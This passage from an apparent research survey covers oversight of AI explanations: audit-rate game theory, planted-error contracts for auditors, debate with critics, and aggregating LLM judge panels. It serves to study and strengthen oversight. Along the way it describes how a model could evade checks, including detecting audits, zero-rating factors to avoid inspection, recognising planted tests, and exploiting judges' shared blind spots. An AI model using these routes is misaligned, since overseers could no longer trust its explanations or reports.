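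Each agent has its own small network for judging the patterns. An agent counts an opponent's pattern as support if it raises the agent's confidence in the classifier's choice, and otherwise as an attack. The exchanges are "free" because one agent may count a pattern as support while another counts it as an attack. An exchange ends when the agents agree or new patterns add little.

There is no independent judge. In training, the first agent is rewarded for being more confident in the classifier's choice, and the second for being less confident. Neither reward depends on whether the patterns caused the original decision.

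Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animals and human faces. Given the patterns from an exchange, the surrogate reproduced 99% of one classifier's decisions about animals and 96% of another's about faces. The best of four standard explanation methods scored 70% and 74% on the same measure. The agents agreed by the end of only 24% of the exchanges about animals and 42% of those about faces.

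The high scores may partly reflect a private code. During training, the surrogate receives patterns only from the set for the class that the original classifier chose. It could therefore learn to recognise the set and infer the decision from it, even if the patterns had nothing to do with how the classifier reached that decision. The setup has no Morgana to expose such a code. A more direct test would be to cover the highlighted regions of the image and see whether the original classifier changes its answer.

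## What does an auditor add?

An auditor checks an explanation directly, for example by covering part of an image and rerunning the classifier, or by looking at the application form. A critic's objection matters only if the judge believes it, but the result of an audit doesn't depend on how well anyone argues. Because each check takes time or computation, the designer has to decide how many explanations to audit.

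### How often must an auditor look?

Suppose that a false explanation gains the proposer g if nobody detects it and loses F if somebody does, while a true explanation gains and loses nothing. If the chance of detection is d, a false explanation has an expected payoff of

(1 − d)g − dF.

Honesty is at least as good when this is zero or less, which means

d ≥ g/(g + F).

With g = 1 and F = 9, the auditor has to catch one false explanation in ten. If audits catch only a share s of the false explanations they inspect, the required audit rate rises to g/(s(g + F)).

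| Share of inspected falsehoods that an audit catches | Audit rate needed if F = 9 | Audit rate needed if F = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 20% | 2% |
| A quarter | 40% | 4% |

The last row applies to an auditor that checks one randomly chosen claim in an explanation with four claims, one of them false. If an audit catches less than a tenth of false explanations, a fine of 9 can't deter them even when the auditor audits every explanation.

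Wrongly condemning true explanations also weakens the incentive, because honest proposers are then sometimes fined too. If audits catch half of the false explanations and condemn 10% of the true ones, the required audit rate for F = 9 rises from 20% to about 24%. The designer also has to estimate g, which for a language model might be the extra reward a judge gives to a more acceptable-sounding explanation. If g is 2 instead of 1, a perfect auditor has to inspect 18% of explanations instead of 10%.

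Raising the fine may not make up for auditing less during training, although the formula implies that a designer can save money this way. At an audit rate of 1%, a batch of 64 explanations has a 53% chance of containing no audits, so many updates would carry no penalty for lying.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off on the quality of a small Qwen model's answers. They trained the model against a reward model with known weaknesses. When they audited an answer, they replaced the usual reward with a more reliable one and fined the model if the usual reward had been much too high. The audit rate times the fine was always 1. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to its original ones 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with 2% of answers audited, and 71.4% with 20% audited.

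Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to rare, huge fines, which let a few samples dominate each update. More frequent audits also give the model more of the reliable reward. Replacing the reward in 5% of cases, with no fine, gained only 1.4 percentage points, but they didn't test this at 20%, where the effect would be larger.

### Why an auditor stops looking

Game theorists began studying inspections in the 1960s to help design arms-control agreements (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the simpler example of a transport company checking tickets. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60, and each check costs €1.50. In equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers, which makes the expected fine equal to the fare. Passengers travel without a ticket 2.5% of the time, which makes the income from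 fines equal to the cost of checking. If everyone paid, the company would save money by withdrawing the inspectors, and passengers would then have no incentive to pay.

In Munich in 1997, fines for fare dodging covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. A model that detects an audit could evade it in the same way.

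An auditor that spends 10 cents on each rerun and earns $1 for each false explanation it finds has the same problem, because it loses money on average once fewer than 10% of explanations are false. Raising the proposer's fine doesn't change this threshold, which depends only on the auditor's cost and reward. It only reduces the amount of auditing needed to keep the proposer indifferent between truth and falsehood. The equilibrium equations of Rohit Agarwal and colleagues have the same property.

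Counting detections doesn't show how hard an auditor is working either. In an example from *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016), the share of people who break a rule is 1 minus the chance of detection. If the inspector catches 20% of offenders, 80 people in 100 offend and 16 get caught. If the inspector catches 80%, 20 offend and 16 again get caught. A manager who sees only the number of detections has to pay the inspector the same in both cases, so the inspector chooses the lower rate, which takes less effort. No payment based on detections can push the detection rate above 50%, where the number of detections peaks. If the fine doubles, the peak moves to 25%, and half the population still offends. With other distributions of the gains from offending, a higher fine can lead to more offences.

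One remedy is to have a program, rather than the auditor, select cases at random and rerun the model whether or not previous audits found anything. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds that when an inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating. But the proposer could still cheat once it knew no audits remained. Drawing each case independently, with no fixed total, avoids this problem.

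Agarwal and colleagues instead change the rewards during training. In their experiment, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote code or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that the code would fail. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had recently worked. The share of problems on which the first model submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, compared with about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards. They trained with each method only once. On a separate set of problems, the model trained with changing rewards also submitted less wrong code, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained with a fixed reward because it declined so often.

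### Planted errors and pay for accuracy

Even if a program chooses the cases, a model acting as auditor may have to design the test and interpret the result. It could skip that work and report that everything is fine. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates this problem with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the day's bills. A bonus for finding a mismatch would tempt Bob to invent one, while a fixed wage would let him skip the count.

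In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then. On those days she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other days only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money. US airport security similarly superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens.

Suppose that 5% of the explanations an auditor receives contain planted errors, the rest are true, and checking each one costs the auditor 10 cents. The designer pays 10.5 cents for approving a true explanation and $2 for rejecting a planted one. An auditor who approves everything or rejects everything without checking earns an average of about 10 cents per explanation. An auditor who checks earns about 20 cents, which leaves 10 after the cost of checking, so slightly higher payments would make checking the best choice. If only 1% of the explanations contained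 planted errors, the payment for rejecting one would have to be $10.

Copying Ann's contract exactly would penalize Bob for reporting real errors. If he found that a waiter had stolen from the till on a day when Ann had taken nothing, reporting it would cost him his wage. This problem doesn't arise in Rahman's equilibrium, because the worker misbehaves only when told to. A designer who expects real errors can pay the auditor only for cases with known answers, some true and some false, and hide them among the others. Rahman mentions that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked its workers this way, using images of known quality. If one case in ten has a known answer, each payment has to be ten times as large.

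For the lender's model, the designer could rerun some refused applications in advance, record the results, and write explanations that contradict them. These planted explanations must look like real ones, and the proposer mustn't tell the auditor which they are. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction. If the proposer and the auditor are copies of one model, the auditor might recognise planted explanations by their style, even if the two exchange no messages.

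The designer could also ask the auditor for the probability that each explanation is false, and score it with Brier's rule on the cases with known answers. The auditor has no reason to invent errors, since it earns as much for confidently confirming a true explanation as for confidently rejecting a false one. But the reward doesn't always justify the cost of checking. At $1 per Brier point, when 5% of explanations are false, checking improves the expected score by 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 cents, less than the 10-cent cost. Planting enough errors to raise the share to 15% increases the gain to 12.75 cents.

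### Choosing what to check

A critic could point the auditor to suspicious explanations. *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* analyses a contest in which a controller asks the loser whether the winner cheated, and tests the winner only after an accusation. This reduces both cheating and testing. However, in the paper's equilibrium, only losers who cheated themselves make accusations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an honest critic.

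Using the proposer's own report to direct the audits is riskier. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can then avoid audits by rating every factor's influence at zero. An honest rating loses points because the auditor estimates the effect from only a few reruns. For example, if changing the postcode flips half of the decisions and the auditor makes three reruns, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average.

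They fix this by assigning part of the audit budget without regard to the report. In simulations with a perfectly rational agent, reserving 10% of the budget this way raised the share of truthful ratings from 63% to about 98%. The right share to reserve depends on how noisy the measurements are. By their formulas, if every factor flips half of the decisions, honest rating scores higher than rating everything at zero only when the reserved share exceeds 25% with three reruns per factor, or 9% with ten.

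*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also lets the audit rate depend on the report, but its policy is designed for the case where the agents coordinate on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, targeted audits improved answers by about as much per audit as random ones. As the model changed, the share of answers selected for targeted audits rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

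### A trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, combine random audits with explanations that are easy to check. In their simulation, one copy of GPT-4.1 acts as a trader and another as a risk manager. The trader proposes a trade and fills in four fields:

- its intent, such as hedging or speculating
- whether the risk is within the limit
- whether the trade's exposure to price changes is within bounds
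- its confidence

The proposal also includes a short text, averaging 17 to 18 words. With probability q, the risk manager audits the proposal by checking some or all of the fields against the simulation's records. It rejects proposals that fail the audit. It also rejects borderline proposals without checkable claims, unless the reported figures are comfortably within the limits.

The comparison condition had only proposed trades, without explanations. Each setting ran for 200 trades with each of five random seeds. About half the trades were borderline, and all of those complied with the limits. With explanations, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the borderline trades at every audit rate. Without explanations, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always did. The two agents' combined payoff at q = 0.3 was 1.61 with explanations and 0.13 without.

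Much of this difference comes from the risk manager's rule, which rejects most borderline trades that come without claims. Audits brought no visible benefit in the main comparison. With explanations, the combined payoff was 1.64 without audits and 1.54 when the risk manager audited everything.

The incentive tests don't show deterrence either. They used an audit rate of 0.3, so the chance of detection could not exceed 30%. The table compares this limit with the chance of detection needed to make honesty the better strategy, assuming that true and false claims take the same effort to write.

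| Trader's gain and penalty | Detection needed | Audits that failed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Gain 2, penalty 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Gain 1, penalty 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, misreporting should have been profitable, but almost no bad trades got through. The acceptance rule or GPT-4.1's ordinary honesty may explain this better than fear of audits. In another test, the risk manager checked only one field per audit. No audit failed, and only 0.6% of approved trades broke the limits. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a spot check disciplined the trader, but a trader that rarely tried to deceive anyone would have produced the same result.

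The simulation shows that a cautious validator can approve more good proposals when they come with checkable claims. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they didn't test free text alone, so they can't separate the effect of the fields from that of the extra information. Most of the fields also concern whether a trade is acceptable, not why the trader proposed it. Intent is the exception, but the auditor could check it only because the simulation had assigned each trader an intent and recorded it, and no such record exists for the lender's model.

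### What an audit of the loan decision can settle

In the loan case, the designer could apply this format by requiring the proposer to submit a short text and name a field, a new value for it and the decision that would follow. The designer should choose which fields the proposer must cover, since the proposer could otherwise make only safe claims.

| Claim | What the auditor can do | Can this settle the claim? |
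|---|---|---|
| The loan exceeds the lender's limit for this income | Check the form and the rules | Yes, but this concerns whether the refusal was right |
| The model would approve this application from another named postcode | Rerun it, several times if the answers vary | Yes |
| Changing the postcode would reverse 30% of refusals | Rerun a random sample | Approximately; 100 cases give a margin of about 9 percentage points |
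| Low income and the postcode were each enough for a refusal | Change each alone, then both | Yes, for the values tested |
| The model inferred the applicant's ethnicity from the postcode | Compare decisions across postcodes | No |
| The model considered income before the postcode | Nothing useful with reruns alone | No |

Audits of this kind test causal accounts directly, and current models don't always do well. Zhang and colleagues compared five models' ratings of what had influenced their answers with the measured effects. The score, 1 minus the average squared error, was 0.965 for school maths problems, 0.709 for questions about social bias, and 0.458 for questions that require several unstated steps. Rating every factor 0.5 would have scored at least 0.75, which is higher than the last two scores.

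Some of that mismatch may come from the test. If a model already knows a fact, deleting it from the prompt may not change the answer, even if the model relied on the fact when it first answered. Zhang and colleagues also changed only one factor at a time, so they could have missed factors that matter in combination.

More reruns can't settle the last two claims in the table. Imagine two models that make the same decision on every possible application. One estimates each applicant's ethnicity from the postcode and penalises some groups, while the other has memorised a penalty for each postcode. Every rerun gives the same result for both, so only evidence from inside the models could tell them apart. Access to the internals may not be enough, since the three activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried didn't improve predictions of a model's behaviour. Until such tools work better,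 a designer can reward claims about what would change the decision and leave claims about the model's inner steps unrewarded.

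## How well do judges and panels combine competing rationales?

When no audit can settle a dispute, or nobody will pay for one, judges have to weigh the proposer's rationale against the critic's. One judge can read everything and decide, or several judges can reach separate verdicts that a program combines. The formulas below work for any yes-or-no question, including whether a particular factor caused a refusal, but the experiments all test whether an answer or a factual statement is right.

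### When the rules disagree

Suppose three judges read the arguments about the refused loan, and each states a probability that the postcode decided it. Two say 0.4 and one says 0.9.

| Way of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not the postcode, by 2 to 1 |
| Vote weighted by the probability each judge gives its own answer | Not the postcode, by 1.2 to 0.9 |
| Vote weighted by each judge's distance from 0.5 | The postcode, by 0.4 to 0.2 |
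| Median probability | 0.40 |
| Average probability | 0.57 |
| Adding log-odds | 0.80 |

Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, so the combined odds are 2/3 × 2/3 × 9, or 4 to 1. This is correct if the judges weighed independent evidence properly and started from a probability of 0.5, but it counts any shared evidence more than once. An average avoids double counting, but it can never be more extreme than the most confident judge's estimate, however many independent judges agree.

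The starting probability also matters. Suppose the judges know that the postcode decides only 20% of refusals, which is odds of 1 to 4. A judge who says 0.4 has then found evidence for the postcode that multiplies the odds by 8/3, and the judge who says 0.9 has found evidence that multiplies them by 36. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds are 1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 × 36, or 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. A majority vote still rejects the postcode, although every judge found evidence for it.

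One judge who reads everything can do better than any of these formulas by looking at the reasons. If the 0.9 came from a critic's claim about a rerun, and the log contradicts that claim, a careful judge ignores the 0.9 and arrives at about 0.31. Deliberation, in which judges discuss the case before giving a final verdict, could produce the same correction, but it could also lead the one judge who understood the evidence to give in to the other two.

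### What a larger panel can add

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for panels. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 87% of the time. If each judge is instead right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 35% with three judges and 29% with seven.

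Language models' errors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate within juries drawn from a single model family. On LLMBar, a test of judging how well responses follow instructions, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those from a formula that includes the correlation were typically off by less than one. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula predicts that three judges who are each 70% accurate will be 70.4% accurate together, and that seven will be 70.6% accurate. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

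*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same problem with medians. None of its three median juries clearly beat the best single judge, though that is a hard standard to meet because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. On 83 cases that a decision model confidently got wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times.

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky study juries in which some judges fail, for example by overrating every answer or always giving the same score. They show that a plain average of scores can be wrong by any amount, however large the jury. They replace the average with a robust estimate, which tolerates failure in up to half the jury.

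A broken judge can do only limited damage to an average of probabilities, because no probability can exceed 1, but log-odds have no such limit. If two judges say 0.3 and a broken one says 0.9999, adding log-odds gives 0.9995, while the median stays at 0.3. However, a robust rule like the median treats any unusual verdict as a fault. In the loan example, it ignores the judge who said 0.9, who may be the only one to have found the decisive evidence. Robust rules also don't help when most of the judges share the mistake.

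### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a single judge decide if a stronger model's solution is right. The stronger model, acting as proposer, solved a problem, and a second instance of it, acting as critic, chose whether to agree with the solution. Both then spoke for two rounds, and the judge gave a verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. This is a fairer comparison than consultancy with randomly assigned sides, where a model may have to defend an answer it would not have given.

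In both conditions, the judge saw the full problem and the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

Accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything, since it would be right 60% of the time if 60% of solutions were correct. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

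2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", a hit is a solution that rightly receives it, a false alarm is a solution that wrongly receives it, and a miss is a solution that should have received it but got the other verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The judge that approves everything scores 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

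| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
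| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Macro-F1 can penalize a judge for approving too often, even if the judge is only guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them and 0.40 when it approves 90%. A critic could therefore raise the score just by making the judge approve less often. That doesn't seem to explain these gains, because in the three pairs that improved, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems, to match the extra computation, also did not eliminate the difference.

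### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (the gpt-oss pair) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pair). All the debaters, including those in the failed pairs, were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

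The table's last column is evidence for the other condition. When a critic appeared, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped working through the problem and instead summarised the two sides, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had reported something similar in debates over logic questions. Of 12 mistaken verdicts by its strongest judge, 11 came from the judge's own errors in logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

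In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, so asking the critic alone would have produced labels of about the same quality. That works only while the critic is honest, and nothing in this experiment rewarded it for lying. A critic that is being trained may learn to invent flaws, which would make the judge's checking much more important.

This may also explain why rebuttals made little difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal did help a weakened judge, but their critic had learned to bluff, so the proposer had false claims to answer. Elasky and colleagues, whose critic could agree with a correct solution, don't extend their finding to training.

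Because they tested only five pairs, they call the lead condition a hypothesis supported by their data, not an established law. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both puzzle pairs improved and two of the three code pairs didn't, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the critic's lead from the effects of differences in the tasks and in the models' general ability.

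### Judges who start with a belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who may already hold a mistaken view. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The 507 human participants each chose a statement before and after reading one debate. About half began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

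| Human judges | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, individual answers | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

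The improvements in the second, third and fourth rows are statistically significant. The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so a 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

Earlier studies do support an advantage for debate with human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could quote from a text that the human judges couldn't see, and the judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found an advantage of 4 to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

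Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from answers that people had given separately. More confident answers were right more often. After a debate, 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all answers. Even so, weighting votes by confidence added little. It beat a plain majority by 2.8 percentage points, or two groups out of 72, and it had the same lead before anyone read the debate.

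Results for language models depended heavily on the model. These judges received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

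To build panels with mixed views, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Seven copies reached 56.3%, which isn't significantly better. However, the design largely determines this result. Most judges held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half, so if every judge had kept its belief, a vote would have been right half the time at any panel size. The experiment shows that voting preserves an error most judges share, but it is much weaker evidence about panels whose judges bring their own beliefs.

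### What happens to a dissenting judge

When judges in panels of identical models deliberated, they mostly followed the majority. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

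Accuracy fell because dissenters gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Right and wrong majorities were equally common here, so conformity alone would not have lowered accuracy.

| Panel, with no need to agree | Dissenters who gave up the right answer | Dissenters who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
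| Three judges from several models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from several models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of three copies, if 100 dissenters had the right answer and 100 had the wrong one, about 26 of the first group would switch to a wrong answer and about 18 of the second would switch to the right one. Outnumbered judges who were right gave way more often, even though they had reported more confidence, on average, than those who were wrong. The evidence for this difference is uncertain, because it could have been due to chance in an analysis of three-judge panels that accounted for confidence (p = 0.22).

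Panels that mixed models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, deliberation raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and the contrast with identical panels is statistically clear. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models themselves. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether discussion was necessary.

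A designer who wants the benefit of discussion can limit the risk by recording each judge's probability and reasons before the discussion starts. If a lone judge then abandons a well-supported probability of 0.9, an auditor can see the change and check the evidence behind the original number.

### Can a varied jury resist manipulation?

Carro and colleagues fixed in advance the statements their debaters argued for. A debater in training could instead search for claims that its judge tends to get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a varied jury could limit the damage. Carro and colleagues add that the same argument predicts that panels will fail when their members share a bias.

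A jury is harder to fool than a single judge if its members' errors are independent. Suppose each judge is wrong about 5% of the claims that a debater could make. If three judges are wrong about the same claims, the debater can win a vote with any claim in that 5%. If their errors are independent, the debater needs a claim that fools at least two of them, and only 0.7% of claims do. With seven independent judges, the claim must fool at least four, and only about one in 5,000 does.

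But a debater that can try thousands of claims might still find one. Low average error is therefore not enough, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not test this worst case. Their results with mixed panels are encouraging, but the correlated errors in mixed-family juries suggest that real blind spots overlap far more than in this calculation.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same danger for human judges. People may answer most ordinary questions correctly, but a trained debater can steer the debate towards unusual questions that they mostly get wrong. The post proposes changing the debate rather than the jury, by letting the critic overrule the judge's answers to up to a small share ε of all questions. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the proposer can then win only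 with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

It is hard to decide which questions to count. If ε refers to ordinary questions, the strange ones may all fall within it, and then an honest proposer whose argument depends on them can't win. If it refers to the questions that debaters actually ask, somebody has to find out how often judges get those wrong, usually without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample.

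UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists weighting judgments by confidence, pooling several people's judgments and letting those people talk beforehand as open questions. Carro and colleagues' human results favour pooling but show only a tiny advantage for confidence weighting and none for discussion.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judges already knew. Debate helped people who couldn't see the source text and people who knew little about the technologies in question. Most of the large models that Carro and colleagues tested already had the right answer more than 84% of the time, so the arguments could add little and could still mislead them. Elasky and colleagues' judges had all the information they needed but often couldn't tell whether a solution was right, and in those cases a better-informed critic could help.

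The critic's freedom to choose a side matters too. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so its choice was evidence, and a judge could do well by following it. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to argue for the false statement, so the judge had to decide which of two equally capable advocates to believe. Elasky and colleagues say that their test of the critic's lead doesn't transfer cleanly to such debates.

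Debate is probably also limited by how well the judge can follow the argument. Carro and colleagues suggest that it works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, which could explain why it failed with Gemma. They call this tentative, since the gap is presumably largest for human judges, who did benefit. Giving model judges personas doesn't have a consistent effect either. In Salman Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without personas. Carro and colleagues' judges with induced beliefs ended up much less accurate, perhaps because the instructions to believe something false overrode what the models knew.

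A judge in the loan dispute is in some ways like the people who benefited, because it starts without knowing why the lender's model refused the loan. A critic that has rerun the model with another postcode would know something the judge doesn't. The judge can check a line of code or a puzzle by working through it again, but it can't confirm just by reading that a rerun took place or what it found. To meet Elasky and colleagues' second condition, the judge would need access to the auditor's log or permission to rerun the model itself.
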